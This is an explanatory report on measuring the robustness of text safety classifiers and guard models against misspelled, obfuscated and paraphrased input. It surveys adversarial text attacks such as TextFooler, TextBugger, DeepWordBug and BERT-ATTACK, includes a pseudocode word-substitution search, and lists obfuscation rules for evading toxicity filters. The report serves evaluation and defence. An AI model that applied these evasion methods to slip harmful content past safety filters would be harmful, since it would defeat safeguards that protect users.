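# Accuracy on perturbed and paraphrased text as a robustness target for safety classifiers

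## What does it mean for a text safety classifier to be robust?

A text safety classifier is a program that labels text as harmful or harmless under some policy. Online platforms run such classifiers on comments and posts, and companies that offer chatbots run them on what users type and what the chatbot replies. People misspell, abbreviate and reword what they write, sometimes by accident and sometimes to get past a filter. A robust classifier still gives the correct label when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. To measure this, developers usually alter texts whose correct labels they know and calculate the percentage that the classifier still labels correctly. Some then set a minimum percentage as a target, such as 70 percent.

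### From word lists to guard models

The simplest safety classifier is a keyword filter, which labels any text containing a banned word as harmful. It takes little compute, and anyone can see why it flagged a text. But it wrongly flags a film review that quotes the villain, and it misses an insult built from polite words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters for cleaning language model training data, one of them a word list, with three newer classifiers. Most of the harm the filters missed was in intellectual property, privacy and political content, but all four also missed 2,948 sentences in the representation and toxicity category.

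Toxicity scorers replaced the list with a model that learns from examples people have labelled. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The service will run only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

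The dominant safety classifiers are now guard models, which are usually fine-tuned language models that screen what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. *Opir* (2026) traces the approach to Llama Guard, which Meta made in 2023 by fine-tuning its Llama 2 language model on six categories of harm. Later guard models do more. For example, Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025) handles both prompts and replies and adds a risk level to its label. Guard models do not agree very well with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* measured Llama Guard's agreement at only 0.30 with Qwen3Guard and 0.34 with a third model, MD-Judge.

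Some of that disagreement is about policy. Mistral AI notes in *Introducing Shieldstral* that the same content can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,000 test items into five severity tiers, then drew the line between harmless and harmful in three places, from strict to loose. Qwen3Guard did best on prompts under the strict policy and lost 19.2 percent of its score under the loose one, even with its settings re-tuned for each. A label is therefore correct only under a stated policy, and a robustness test has to keep that policy fixed while changing the wording.

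### How a score becomes a label

Most classifiers produce a number first and a label second. *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on Mistral's guard model, gives a clean example. The model receives a text and a yes/no question, such as whether the text promotes violence. It computes one raw value for the answer "yes", call it a, and one for "no", call it b. The score is

s = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

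which always lies between 0 and 1. With a = 2 and b = 1 the score is 0.73. The label then depends on the decision threshold, the score at which the output turns from harmless to harmful. Shieldstral's threshold is 0.5, so 0.73 means harmful. A comment plugin described in the Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* rejects a comment only when its Perspective score exceeds 0.8, and at that threshold a score of 0.73 would pass.

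Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a threshold of 0.03 as blocking more prompts but raising more false alarms, and 0.50 as the reverse. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that two well-known guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, did best at about 0.1 rather than the customary 0.5. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, chose thresholds in two more principled ways. One threshold best balances the harmful texts caught against the false alarms, and the other, a pessimistic one, is low enough to catch every harmful text in their evaluation set.

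For some classifiers, changing the decision threshold has little effect on the verdicts. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8 percent of the scores from a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict were at zero or one.

The decision threshold matters for robustness because a misspelling typically shifts the classifier's score slightly. A drop from 0.73 to 0.60 changes the label at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5.

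### Misses, false alarms and accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 200 texts, half of them harmful.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier labels harmless, which is 30 percent here. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it labels harmful, which is 10 percent. Accuracy is the share of all texts that it labels correctly, which is 160 out of 200, or 80 percent.

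Accuracy depends on the proportion of harmful texts in the test set. If only 1 text in 100 is harmful, the two error rates above give an accuracy of 89.8 percent, while a classifier that labels everything harmless scores 99 percent. If every text is harmful, accuracy is 100 percent minus the miss rate, and a classifier that labels everything harmful scores 100 percent. Hu (2026) therefore balanced the two classes in *Safety-Flag*, taking about 200 texts from each of seven existing benchmarks.

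Even on balanced data, classifiers with similar accuracy can make very different errors. In Hu's results, the language models Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini have accuracies of 82.7 and 84.7 percent. Gemma missed 7.5 percent of the harmful texts and flagged 27.2 percent of the harmless ones, while gpt-4.1-mini missed 24.9 percent and flagged 5.7 percent. A children's forum would prefer Gemma because it misses less harmful text, and a newspaper's comment section would prefer gpt-4.1-mini because it flags less harmless text. Among the guard models, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of the harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent, though some of ShieldGemma's misses occur because its policy covers only four types of harm. All of these error rates are for text that nobody has altered to fool a classifier.

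### Adversarial examples in pictures and in text

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person would still label it as before. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, put the requirement as a change that preserves the label and fools machines but not humans. The idea took hold in image recognition, where it has a neat mathematical form. A picture is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. Researchers fix a small amount ε and allow every picture x′ in which no number differs from the original x by more than ε:

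|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The allowed pictures form a "ball" of radius ε around the original picture x. If ε is small enough, no viewer notices the difference, so the correct label stays the same. A classifier is robust at x if it gives that label to every picture in the ball. Two laboratories that use the same ε and the same original pictures are testing the same thing, and for some models they can prove that no picture in the ball causes an error.

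Every change to a text is perceptible, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) observed in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. The number of edits is also a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. "The film is now worth seeing" and "The film is not worth seeing" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings, while "A delightful picture" and "I enjoyed this movie a great deal" share almost no words but are both positive. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), an adversarial edit defeats its purpose if it changes the output a classifier *should* give. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, reproduce a case in which an automatic method made such an edit, changing a reviewer's "I love the way that it took chances" to "I hate the way", which reverses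 the correct label.

Researchers have therefore written their own rules for which changes to allow, and these differ. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sort the rules into limits on meaning, grammar, edit distance and how suspicious the result looks. Eger and Benz allow ungrammatical strings as long as people can read them, and Chen and colleagues do not require changes to be imperceptible. Kezins and colleagues call defining a workable, meaningful neighbourhood for text an open problem.

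Researchers recorded the internal numbers that each of three classifiers computed for 10,000 toxic texts, then drew boxes around those numbers. Every configuration of boxes contained a point that the classifier would label harmless. But nobody can turn such a point back into a sentence, so it remains unclear whether any text a person might write would produce such a point.

### Three ways to count

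An evaluator starts with n seed texts, which are original texts with known labels, and makes m altered versions of each under a given rule. These versions may include perturbations, which edit characters or words, and paraphrases, which reword the whole text. Robustness can then refer to at least three quantities.

- Perturbed accuracy = versions with the correct label ÷ (n × m)
- Worst-case accuracy = seed texts whose m versions *all* get the correct label ÷ n
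- Paraphrase consistency = seed texts whose m versions all get the *same* label, right or wrong, ÷ n

Perturbed accuracy is an average over a fixed set. Worst-case accuracy counts a seed as correct only if the classifier labels every version of it correctly. Paraphrase consistency, which one can also define by agreement between pairs of versions, doesn't require correct labels, so an operator can compute it on unreviewed texts. However, the versions must have the same meaning.

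A small invented example shows how much the three can differ. Under the policy, an insult aimed at the person addressed is harmful and everything else is harmless. Each of five seed texts has three versions. The versions of the first might be "You are a complte clown", "You're a total clown" and "What a clown you are". The labels are H for harmful and N for harmless.

| Seed text | Correct label | Classifier A | Classifier B |
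|---|---|---|---|
| You are a complete clown. | H | H H H | H H N |
| You are as dumb as a brick. | H | H N H | N H H |
| You have the charm of a wet sock. | H | N N N | H N H |
| The clown in this film is terrible. | N | N N N | N H N |
| I enjoyed every minute of this film. | N | N N N | N N N |

Counting across the rows, with a third classifier that answers "harmless" to everything:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Always "harmless" |
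|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed accuracy | 11/15 = 73% | 11/15 = 73% | 6/15 = 40% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 3/5 = 60% | 1/5 = 20% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Paraphrase consistency | 4/5 = 80% | 1/5 = 20% | 5/5 = 100% |

Classifiers A and B have the same accuracy on perturbed text. A's errors are mostly on one seed, the wet sock insult, which contains no rude words and which A gets wrong every time. B's errors are spread across seeds, so a person who tries three wordings will find an error on four out of five seeds. The third classifier is perfectly consistent across wordings but doesn't detect any unsafe text.

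Worst-case accuracy can never exceed perturbed accuracy or consistency. Consistency minus worst-case accuracy is the share of seeds that the classifier gets wrong in every version. For a given perturbed accuracy, how low worst-case accuracy can fall depends on the number of versions per seed. If each seed has 100 versions and the classifier gets one version of each seed wrong, perturbed accuracy is 99 percent and worst-case accuracy is zero.

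Real classifiers show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from film reviews and added typing errors, making at least 100 versions of each sentence at every level of damage. RoBERTa-base, a widely used language model, classified the original sentences as positive or negative with 95.3 percent accuracy. At the lightest level of damage, its average accuracy across the versions was 90.1 percent and its worst-case accuracy was 35.5 percent. At the next level, its average accuracy was 84.5 percent and its worst-case accuracy was 13.5 percent.

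A text usually has far too many allowed versions to test them all, so testers sample or search. They may miss versions that the classifier gets wrong, so any measured worst-case accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. When Chen and colleagues used the classifier's own scores to choose which words to misspell, worst-case accuracy at the lightest level was 66.3 percent, well above the 35.5 percent from random typing errors. They suspect that the guided search had fewer versions to try because it changed only the words it ranked as important. Instead of worst-case accuracy, many papers report the attack success rate, which is usually the share of correctly labelled seeds for which the search finds a version with the wrong label. For the random typing errors above, that rate is roughly 63 percent.

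### One number and a pass mark

The target this report examines uses the first of the three quantities, perturbed accuracy. An evaluator runs the classifier on a fixed set of altered texts and calls it robust if its accuracy on them reaches a pass mark, such as 70 percent.

A fixed accuracy target appeals to buyers, developers and regulators. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and describes buyers as having no reliable basis for choosing among them. A developer with a new version every few weeks wants to know whether to ship it, and a fixed test set with a fixed pass mark gives an answer the same afternoon. Regulators benefit because an outsider can rerun the test without seeing how the classifier works. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists risks that safeguards should reduce, and *BELLS-O* matched its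 harm categories to the code so that companies could demonstrate coverage. A pass mark would also state what score is enough, whether or not anyone can justify that score.

Waibl and colleagues report detection, false alarms, speed and cost separately instead of merging them into one score, because the right balance depends on where the classifier will run. In the example above, A and B would both meet a 70 percent threshold for perturbed accuracy but miss the same threshold for worst-case accuracy.

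## How are the altered test texts made?

How hard an altered test set is depends on how the edits are chosen, so two evaluators who start from the same film reviews can produce sets of very different difficulty. Most published methods still follow one procedure, which *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides into four parts: a goal, usually a changed label; a transformation, which proposes edits; constraints, which rule some edits out; and a search method, which selects the next edit to try. The paper's software includes 16 published methods rebuilt from such parts. A new method often reuses most of an older one and adds one or two new parts.

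### Searching for a version that fails

The evaluator collects seed texts that people have already labelled, normally from an existing test set, and sets aside those that the classifier gets wrong before anyone has edited them. The next job is to find the words on which the classifier relies most. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, deleted one word at a time and recorded how far the score for the correct label fell:

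importance(w) = F(x) − F(x without w)

Here x is the text and F is the classifier's score for the correct label. If deleting a word is enough to change the label, they also add the rise in the new label's score, which moves the word further up the ranking. The search then replaces words from the top of the ranking down:

```
INPUT: seed text x, correct label y, classifier, query budget

score x, then score x again with each word deleted
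rank the words by how much their deletion lowers the score for y
for each word, starting at the top of the ranking:
    propose replacements
    reject those that break a grammar or similarity rule
    score the text with each remaining replacement
    if some replacement changes the label:
        return the version closest in meaning to x
    otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the score most
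    if the query budget runs out: stop
report that the search failed
```

In this example, a classifier scores film reviews from 0 to 1 and labels a review positive if it scores 0.5 or higher. The seed text is "A charming film with a superb cast." All the scores are invented.

| Query | What changes | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.94 |
| 2 | Delete "superb" | 0.58 |
| 3 | Delete "charming" | 0.71 |
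| 4 | Delete "cast" | 0.92 |
| 5 | Delete "film" | 0.93 |
| 6 | "superb" becomes "splendid" | 0.81 |
| 7 | "superb" becomes "first-rate" (kept) | 0.66 |
| 8 | also, "charming" becomes "delightful" | 0.57 |
| 9 | also, "charming" becomes "winsome" | 0.44 |
| 10 | also, "charming" becomes "beguiling" | 0.47 |

The search skips "a" and "with", since most methods don't replace such words. "Superb" has the highest importance, 0.94 − 0.58 = 0.36, so the search tries to replace it first. Its candidate replacements also included "superbly", which the grammar rule excluded as an adverb, and "mediocre", which the similarity rule excluded. Neither of the two remaining candidates changes the label, so the search keeps "first-rate" and moves on to "charming". Two replacements for "charming" bring the score below 0.5. "Winsome" gives the lower score, but the search returns "beguiling" because it is closer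 to the seed on the similarity measure. The classifier now labels "A beguiling film with a first-rate cast" negative, although any reader would take it as praise.

The outcome depends partly on the query budget, which is unrelated to the classifier's ability to interpret English. With a budget of eight queries, the search would have failed and the evaluator would have counted this seed as a success for the classifier. Real searches take more than ten queries. Against BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, Jin and colleagues needed 166 queries on average for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words.

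### Changing characters

The simplest transformation is a spelling mistake. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepWordBug, which edits the highest-ranked words by swapping two neighbouring letters ("artist" becomes "artsit") or by substituting, deleting or inserting a single letter. It ranks the words once, then misspells them in order until it reaches a fixed limit on character edits, without checking whether the classifier's label has changed.

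The main experiments allowed up to 30 edits per text. Emails in the spam data average 190 words, so 30 misspelled words are about 16 percent of an average email. The news items average 41 words, so 30 misspelled words would be nearly three-quarters of an average item. A fixed number of edits is a much looser limit for short texts than for long ones, and many of the texts that safety classifiers check are short.

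The word-based classifiers of that period looked up each word in a dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. Gao and colleagues estimated that about eight billion seven-letter strings are possible and that a typical dictionary holds at most 50,000 words. Almost any misspelling therefore turned a word into "unknown", so the choice among the four edits made little difference. Newer language models split an unfamiliar word into fragments that are in their vocabulary, so a misspelled word still carries some information.

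For each word it alters, TextBugger (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tries five edits and keeps the one that lowers the score most. Applied to "foolish", these give "f oolish" (a space), "folish" (a missing letter), "fooilsh" (a swap), "fo0lish" (a look-alike character) and "silly" (a different word). To keep the result readable, the method leaves the first and last letters in place when it swaps or deletes, and it inserts spaces only into words of fewer than six characters, though the paper's illustration splits the seven-letter "foolish". For longer documents, it first scores each sentence separately so it can focus on those that most affect the label. The attack fails if the altered text falls below a minimum similarity to the original.

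Eger and Benz's collection of test edits, Zéroe, applies ten kinds of character change at random, without a search. They justify most of these changes on the grounds that people can still read the result. For example, readers cope well when the inner letters of a word change places, and text messages have long dropped vowels. "Adversarial attacks are harmless" becomes "dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss" without its vowels and "Advorcariel attaks are harmless" when a program respells it by sound. To find look-alike characters, they drew some 65,000 characters as small images, trained a neural network on the images and used it to find the 20 nearest neighbours of each. They included a full shuffle of each word's letters for completeness, though they didn't expect people to read it easily.

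A single setting p, at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, controls how much of a text Zéroe changes. It is the share of words to alter and, for several of the edits, also the chance of altering each character within a word. As Eger and Benz note, this makes the levels hard to compare across edits. In a text of n words, cutting off final letters removes roughly p × n characters, while inserting stray symbols adds roughly p² × n × m, where m is the length of a word. For 100 words of six letters and p = 0.5, that is 50 characters removed or 150 added, so two test sets both labelled "medium noise" may differ threefold in how much they change.

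### Replacing words

Misspellings are easy to notice, and a spell checker can undo many of them. Substituting whole words avoids both problems but makes it harder to preserve the text's meaning. The main methods differ in where they get the replacement words.

PWWS, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), takes synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words and their relations. For each word, it finds the synonym that lowers the score most. It then ranks the words by that drop multiplied by a weight that increases with how much the classifier relied on the original word. A word ranks high only if it matters to the classifier and has an effective synonym. PWWS also swaps names, for instance replacing a place name with the one most common in texts that carry other labels. This probably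 preserves the sentiment of a film review, but it would change a factual claim.

TextFooler, the method of Jin and colleagues, represents every word as a list of numbers, a vector, and proposes the 50 nearest neighbours. Nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ordinary word vectors are risky for finding synonyms because words that appear in similar contexts, including opposites, get similar vectors. Li, Ji and colleagues found "better" among the nearest neighbours of "worst" in one widely used set. TextFooler therefore uses vectors that researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together.

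Both methods propose the same replacements for a word wherever it appears. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead uses BERT to find words that fit the position. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, but the method leaves the original word visible, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well predict "dog", which changes the meaning. The method then takes BERT's most likely alternatives. On the long film reviews, it needed 454 queries per text, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 11.4 percent, compared with 13.6 percent for TextFooler. A related method, BAE, also draws its candidates from BERT.

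*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) compares the number of candidates and the rules used in these four methods. The table combines that comparison with the rules from the original papers.

| Method | Candidates per word | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | All WordNet synonyms, plus one substitute for a name | None beyond the choice of candidates |
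| TextFooler | 50 nearest word vectors | Same part of speech; minimum similarity for the word and for the sentence |
| BERT-ATTACK | 48 suggestions from BERT | No antonyms in sentiment tasks; a cap on the share of words changed; minimum similarity for the sentence |
| BAE | 50 suggestions from BERT | Minimum similarity of 0.936 for the sentence |

Ren and colleagues ask for correct spelling, correct grammar and stable meaning, but they rely on WordNet for all three and don't check the finished sentence. One of their successful alterations changes a "funny" film to a "laughable" one. BERT-ATTACK removes antonyms only for sentiment tasks, so anyone adapting it to a safety classifier has to decide whether to remove them there too.

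The sentence-level rule turns the whole text into a vector and compares it with the seed's vector. When Jin and colleagues removed the rule, accuracy on the short film reviews fell from 11.5 to 6.2 percent because the search had more versions to choose from, though many of the extra versions were nonsense. In the sentence "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the search replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the rule and with "diction" when it didn't. The rule helps, but it still allowed "very affective", which a reviewer would not write.

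The same method can be run with different settings. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as TextFooler's minimum similarity between words, while *BERT is Robust!* lists it as 0.5. The lower minimum allows more candidate words, which makes the test harder, perhaps unfairly. A report that a classifier "withstood TextFooler" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the minimum used.

### Rewriting whole sentences

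Paraphrase methods reword the whole text at once, so they don't need to rank its words. The evaluator generates several rewordings and keeps all that preserve the meaning or, for a harder test, only those that also change the classifier's label.

Back-translation is the oldest of these methods still in use. A program translates the text into another language and then back. "The film was far too long" might come back from French as "The film lasted much too long." The evaluator has little control over what changes, and a good translation program may leave the sentence almost unchanged. Jin and colleagues describe earlier work that compared back-translated pairs to extract general replacement rules, which researchers could then apply to any text.

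Syntax-controlled rewriting gives the evaluator more control by letting them choose the sentence structure. The best-known system, SCPN, takes a sentence and a target structure. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes using SCPN in two steps, in which one network expands a rough template into a full sentence structure and a second network writes a sentence that fits. The paper used the ten most frequent templates in a large collection of paraphrases. Given a template that begins with a subordinate clause, SCPN should turn "I liked the film because the cast was superb" into "Because the cast was superb, I liked the film." Some sentences have no natural version in a given structure, and the network then writes something awkward or wrong.

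*Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan, 2019) uses a single network to both paraphrase text and alter its characters. A classifier that handles each change separately may still fail when they are combined, and people who reword a post to get it past a filter can do both.

Style transfer keeps the content and changes the register. "I enjoyed this film" might become "This film hath gladdened my heart" in a biblical style, or a terse, lower-case chat message. This tests whether the classifier has learned to associate a label with a writing style, for example by treating formal prose as harmless.

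Language models can now do all of this on request. The evaluator asks one model for several rewordings of each seed, then asks a second model, the judge, whether each has the same meaning. Suppose the seed is "The film is slow, but I enjoyed it." The judge should accept "It takes its time, yet I had fun" and reject "The film is slow and hard to enjoy." For some rewordings, whether they enter the test depends on the judge's instructions. "I enjoyed the film" drops the complaint about the pace, so a judge told to check for the same meaning should reject it, but a judge told to check for the same label should accept it.

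The judge's strictness also affects scores. A very strict judge accepts only rewordings close to the seed, which makes the test easier, while a lenient one lets through texts whose correct label has changed. If that happens in 10 percent of the accepted texts and nobody corrects their labels, a perfect classifier scores only 90 percent.

### Random, guided and borrowed edits

The same transformation can produce an easy or a nearly impossible test, depending on how the evaluator chooses where to apply it. Jin and colleagues measured this by running TextFooler against BERT as designed, then again on randomly chosen words, with the same share of words changed.

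| Task | Accuracy on original texts | Random words altered | Highest-ranked words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% |
| Sentence pairs | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% |

On news topics, the same classifier would comfortably exceed a 70 percent pass mark under one procedure and fall almost 60 points short of it under the other. Even the "random" column is harsher than it sounds, because only the position of the edits was random and the search still used the classifier's scores to pick each replacement word.

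Ren and colleagues used "random" in another sense, for a baseline that swaps in random synonyms until the label changes. This baseline lowered one film-review classifier's accuracy to 45.4 percent by replacing 22 percent of the words, while PWWS lowered it to 5.5 percent by replacing 3.8 percent. Zéroe's edits are strictly random because they are made without using a classifier. The number of attempts also matters. Random typing errors did more damage than the guided search when Chen and colleagues allowed them at least 100 tries per sentence.

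Guided edits also distort comparisons between classifiers. A search against classifier A finds A's weaknesses, so if the evaluator then tests classifier B on the same texts, B's score depends partly on how closely it resembles A. Jin and colleagues collected altered film reviews that had fooled one classifier and tested two others on them. BERT correctly labelled 90.2 percent of the texts that had fooled a simpler network, and the simpler network correctly labelled 84.1 percent of the texts that had fooled BERT. Each target classifier scores zero on its own set because the set contains only texts that fooled it. A benchmark made from the first set would therefore rank BERT far above the simpler network, and one made from the second would reverse the ranking.

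Edits made to fool one classifier work much better on another if the two are similar. Gao and colleagues made misspelled texts to fool one of four similarly designed networks and tested them on the others, where accuracy fell from around 90 percent to between 20 and 50 percent. All four networks were word-based, so a misspelling that turned a word into "unknown" for one would usually do the same for the others.

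Evaluators can also collect alterations that people have already made. One of Zéroe's edits uses real typing errors from Wikipedia's edit history. ANTHRO, a method from 2022, replaces words with altered spellings drawn from several hundred thousand that people wrote online. NoisyHate, a test set from 2023, places such human spellings in toxic comments and has people check the results. People have actually used these edits, whereas a user is unlikely to get 1,134 attempts at one post with a score after each. However, collected edits only show what people did in the past, and people adapt their spelling to the filter they face. A collection from public pages also probably contains more spellings that got past the filters of the time than spellings that did not.

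### Freezing the results into a test set

A search produces different texts for every classifier. To get a static test set, someone has to decide which results to keep. AdvGLUE, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, became a model for how to do so. It starts from GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes film-review sentiment, and applies 14 methods, among them TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and SCPN. The searches run against three stand-in classifiers, one based on BERT and two on RoBERTa. The altered texts then pass through several filters:

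- A text must fool all three stand-ins, including the two that the search did not target.
- Word-level methods may change at most 15 percent of the words. For sentence-level methods, only the versions most similar to the seed stay in.
- Five crowd workers label each remaining text. At least four must agree, and the majority must choose the seed's label.

On film reviews, TextFooler changed the label of 95.4 percent of the seeds that its target had labelled correctly, but only 9.0 percent yielded a text that passed every filter. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of around 90 percent of the texts to changed or ambiguous meaning. By their own breakdown, however, the automatic filters had already removed 60 to 80 percent because those texts failed to fool the other stand-ins or changed too many words, and neither fault makes a label wrong. The crowd workers' verdicts account for the rest.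 *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, a 2024 study of Tibetan, nevertheless repeats the 90 percent figure as the reason for human checks. It also screens texts automatically before annotators rate them from 1 to 5, and a text enters the benchmark only if every annotator gives it a 4 or 5.

The finished AdvGLUE test set has 4,978 texts, including 1,420 film reviews and some texts that people wrote by hand for earlier benchmarks. Wang and colleagues kept it hidden, so developers must upload their classifier to receive a score. None of the ten classifiers in the original paper reached 70 percent on the film reviews, and a large version of BERT got 33 percent, which is worse than guessing. Scores are low partly because most of the texts were selected for having fooled three other classifiers, so BERT's result doesn't show how often it would mislabel reworded film reviews in general.

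Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, kept every successful alteration instead of a few. Their benchmark contains 1.5 million altered texts, made by running 12 methods against three classifiers on six datasets, three for sentiment and three for abuse. Each search could make at most 500 queries. People checked only a sample, so the quality varies. Given the review "the acting is amateurish", two methods misspelled the last word, and a third replaced it with "enthusiastic", which reverses the verdict. The software also affected the results, with TextBugger succeeding on 57 percent of long film reviews in one toolkit and 79 percent in another.

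Asthana and colleagues built TCAB to train systems that recognise which method altered a text. It would make a poor robustness test because each of the three target classifiers would score zero on the texts altered to fool it. In the abuse data, only toxic texts were altered, since attackers usually want to evade a filter. A classifier that labels everything toxic would therefore get a perfect score on these texts.

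BODEGA, from *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024), fixes only the seed texts, about 400 for each of four tasks related to misinformation, such as recognising propaganda. It runs a new search for edits against each classifier. The edits therefore target that classifier's own weaknesses, which avoids the problem of reusing edits made against another classifier. However, no two classifiers are tested on exactly the same texts, and the result depends on how good the search method is.

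BODEGA also handles similarity differently. Przybyła and colleagues argue that nobody can say in general how many words one may change in a news article before it loses its credibility. They therefore set no minimum. A search earns nothing for a text that leaves the label unchanged, and for a text that changes it, the score rises with similarity to the seed. One part of the score comes from a model that compares meanings, and the other counts characters:

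character similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

Turning "The film is superb." into "The film is suprb." takes one edit in 19 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95. This means the evaluator doesn't need an arbitrary cut-off. However, the result measures the quality of the alterations, not the percentage of correct labels, so it can't be compared directly with a pass mark of 70 percent.

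### Disguising the harmless texts too

If a test set alters only toxic texts, odd spelling becomes a reliable sign of toxicity. The Korean dataset KOTOX, described in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), removes that shortcut by pairing each toxic sentence with a neutral counterpart and disguising both in the same way. Specialists in Korean linguistics reviewed 7,555 existing pairs and kept 2,294 for the dataset to disguise.

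The rules fall into five classes, for which Lee and colleagues give English equivalents. A rule may respell words by sound ("crazy cat" becomes "krazy kat"), substitute characters that look alike, switch language or script ("see you tomorrow" becomes "see you mañana"), reorder syllables and spaces ("funny sentence" becomes "fnuny sentnece"), or scatter symbols and emoji through the text. Korean is easy to alter in these ways because its script builds each syllable as a block of two or three parts, and a writer can replace one part while keeping the word recognisable.

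For each pair, the program draws a rule at random and applies it to both sentences at the same rate. It then checks the two results against conditions that prevent one rule from spoiling another's edits. If the check fails, it discards the attempt and draws a different rule. It does this three times per pair, with rules from two, three and four classes, producing 3 × 2,294 = 6,882 disguised pairs. Of these, 690 form the test set and the rest are used for training and tuning. No classifier guides the choice of edits, so the set does not favour classifiers that happen to differ from some original target.

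To check that people can still read the disguised texts, Lee and colleagues asked three native speakers to restore 500 of them. The speakers averaged 82 on a measure of how closely the letter sequences match the original, where 100 is a perfect match. A language model trained on KOTOX scored 36.

A classifier that flags all disguised text, regardless of its meaning, would score 100 percent on TCAB's altered abuse texts but only 50 percent on KOTOX's disguised pairs, because it would also flag every neutral sentence. Such false alarms would affect real people, since disguised writing is often innocent. Lee and colleagues derived their rules from posts on travel and review sites, including Agoda, Booking.com and Google Maps, where Korean users had disguised ordinary reviews.

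## Are the altered texts still harmful?

A program that alters an insult usually gives the new version the same label as the old one, without anyone checking whether it is still an insult. The program keeps trying edits until the classifier changes its label, and the evaluator counts that change as a mistake. But if the edit has removed the insult, the text should be labeled "harmless" in the test set too.

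Evaluators copy the original text's label to the altered text because checking is expensive. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) generated 936,742 altered toxic texts in *TaeBench*, far more than a team of annotators could read. Most methods rely on similarity rules and assume that a text which keeps its meaning also keeps its label. That assumption can fail. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the example of a classifier that tells modern English from Shakespeare's, where changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. Similarly, removing "damn" from "You are a damn fool" barely changes the meaning, but the sentence no longer breaks a policy against swearing.

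### How an edit removes the harm

Zhu and colleagues print one edit that keeps the original insult and some that don't. The first changes "Because Sword is an imbecile!" to "Because Sword is an knucklehead!", which is ungrammatical but still insulting. One of the others turns the "incompetent idiots" running Seattle into "capable geeks", which is closer to a compliment. A classifier that labels the new sentence harmless is right, but the search counts that label as a successful attack.

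Synonym lists cause some of these errors because many words have several senses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common methods propose many invalid replacements, and that methods based on WordNet ignore differences in sense. In "You are so dense", "dense" means stupid, so replacing it with "compact" removes the insult. Methods that use a language model to suggest replacements can choose words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, such as "geeks" for "idiots".

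An edit can also change who or what the text attacks. "People who talk during films are idiots" insults a group of people, while "Talking during films is idiotic" criticises a habit. Many policies treat the two differently, and a paraphrasing program can easily turn one into the other.

Other edits make the text nonsensical. TextFooler changed a review's "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". If readers can't work out what a sentence means, its correct label is hard to determine.

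### What people found when they checked

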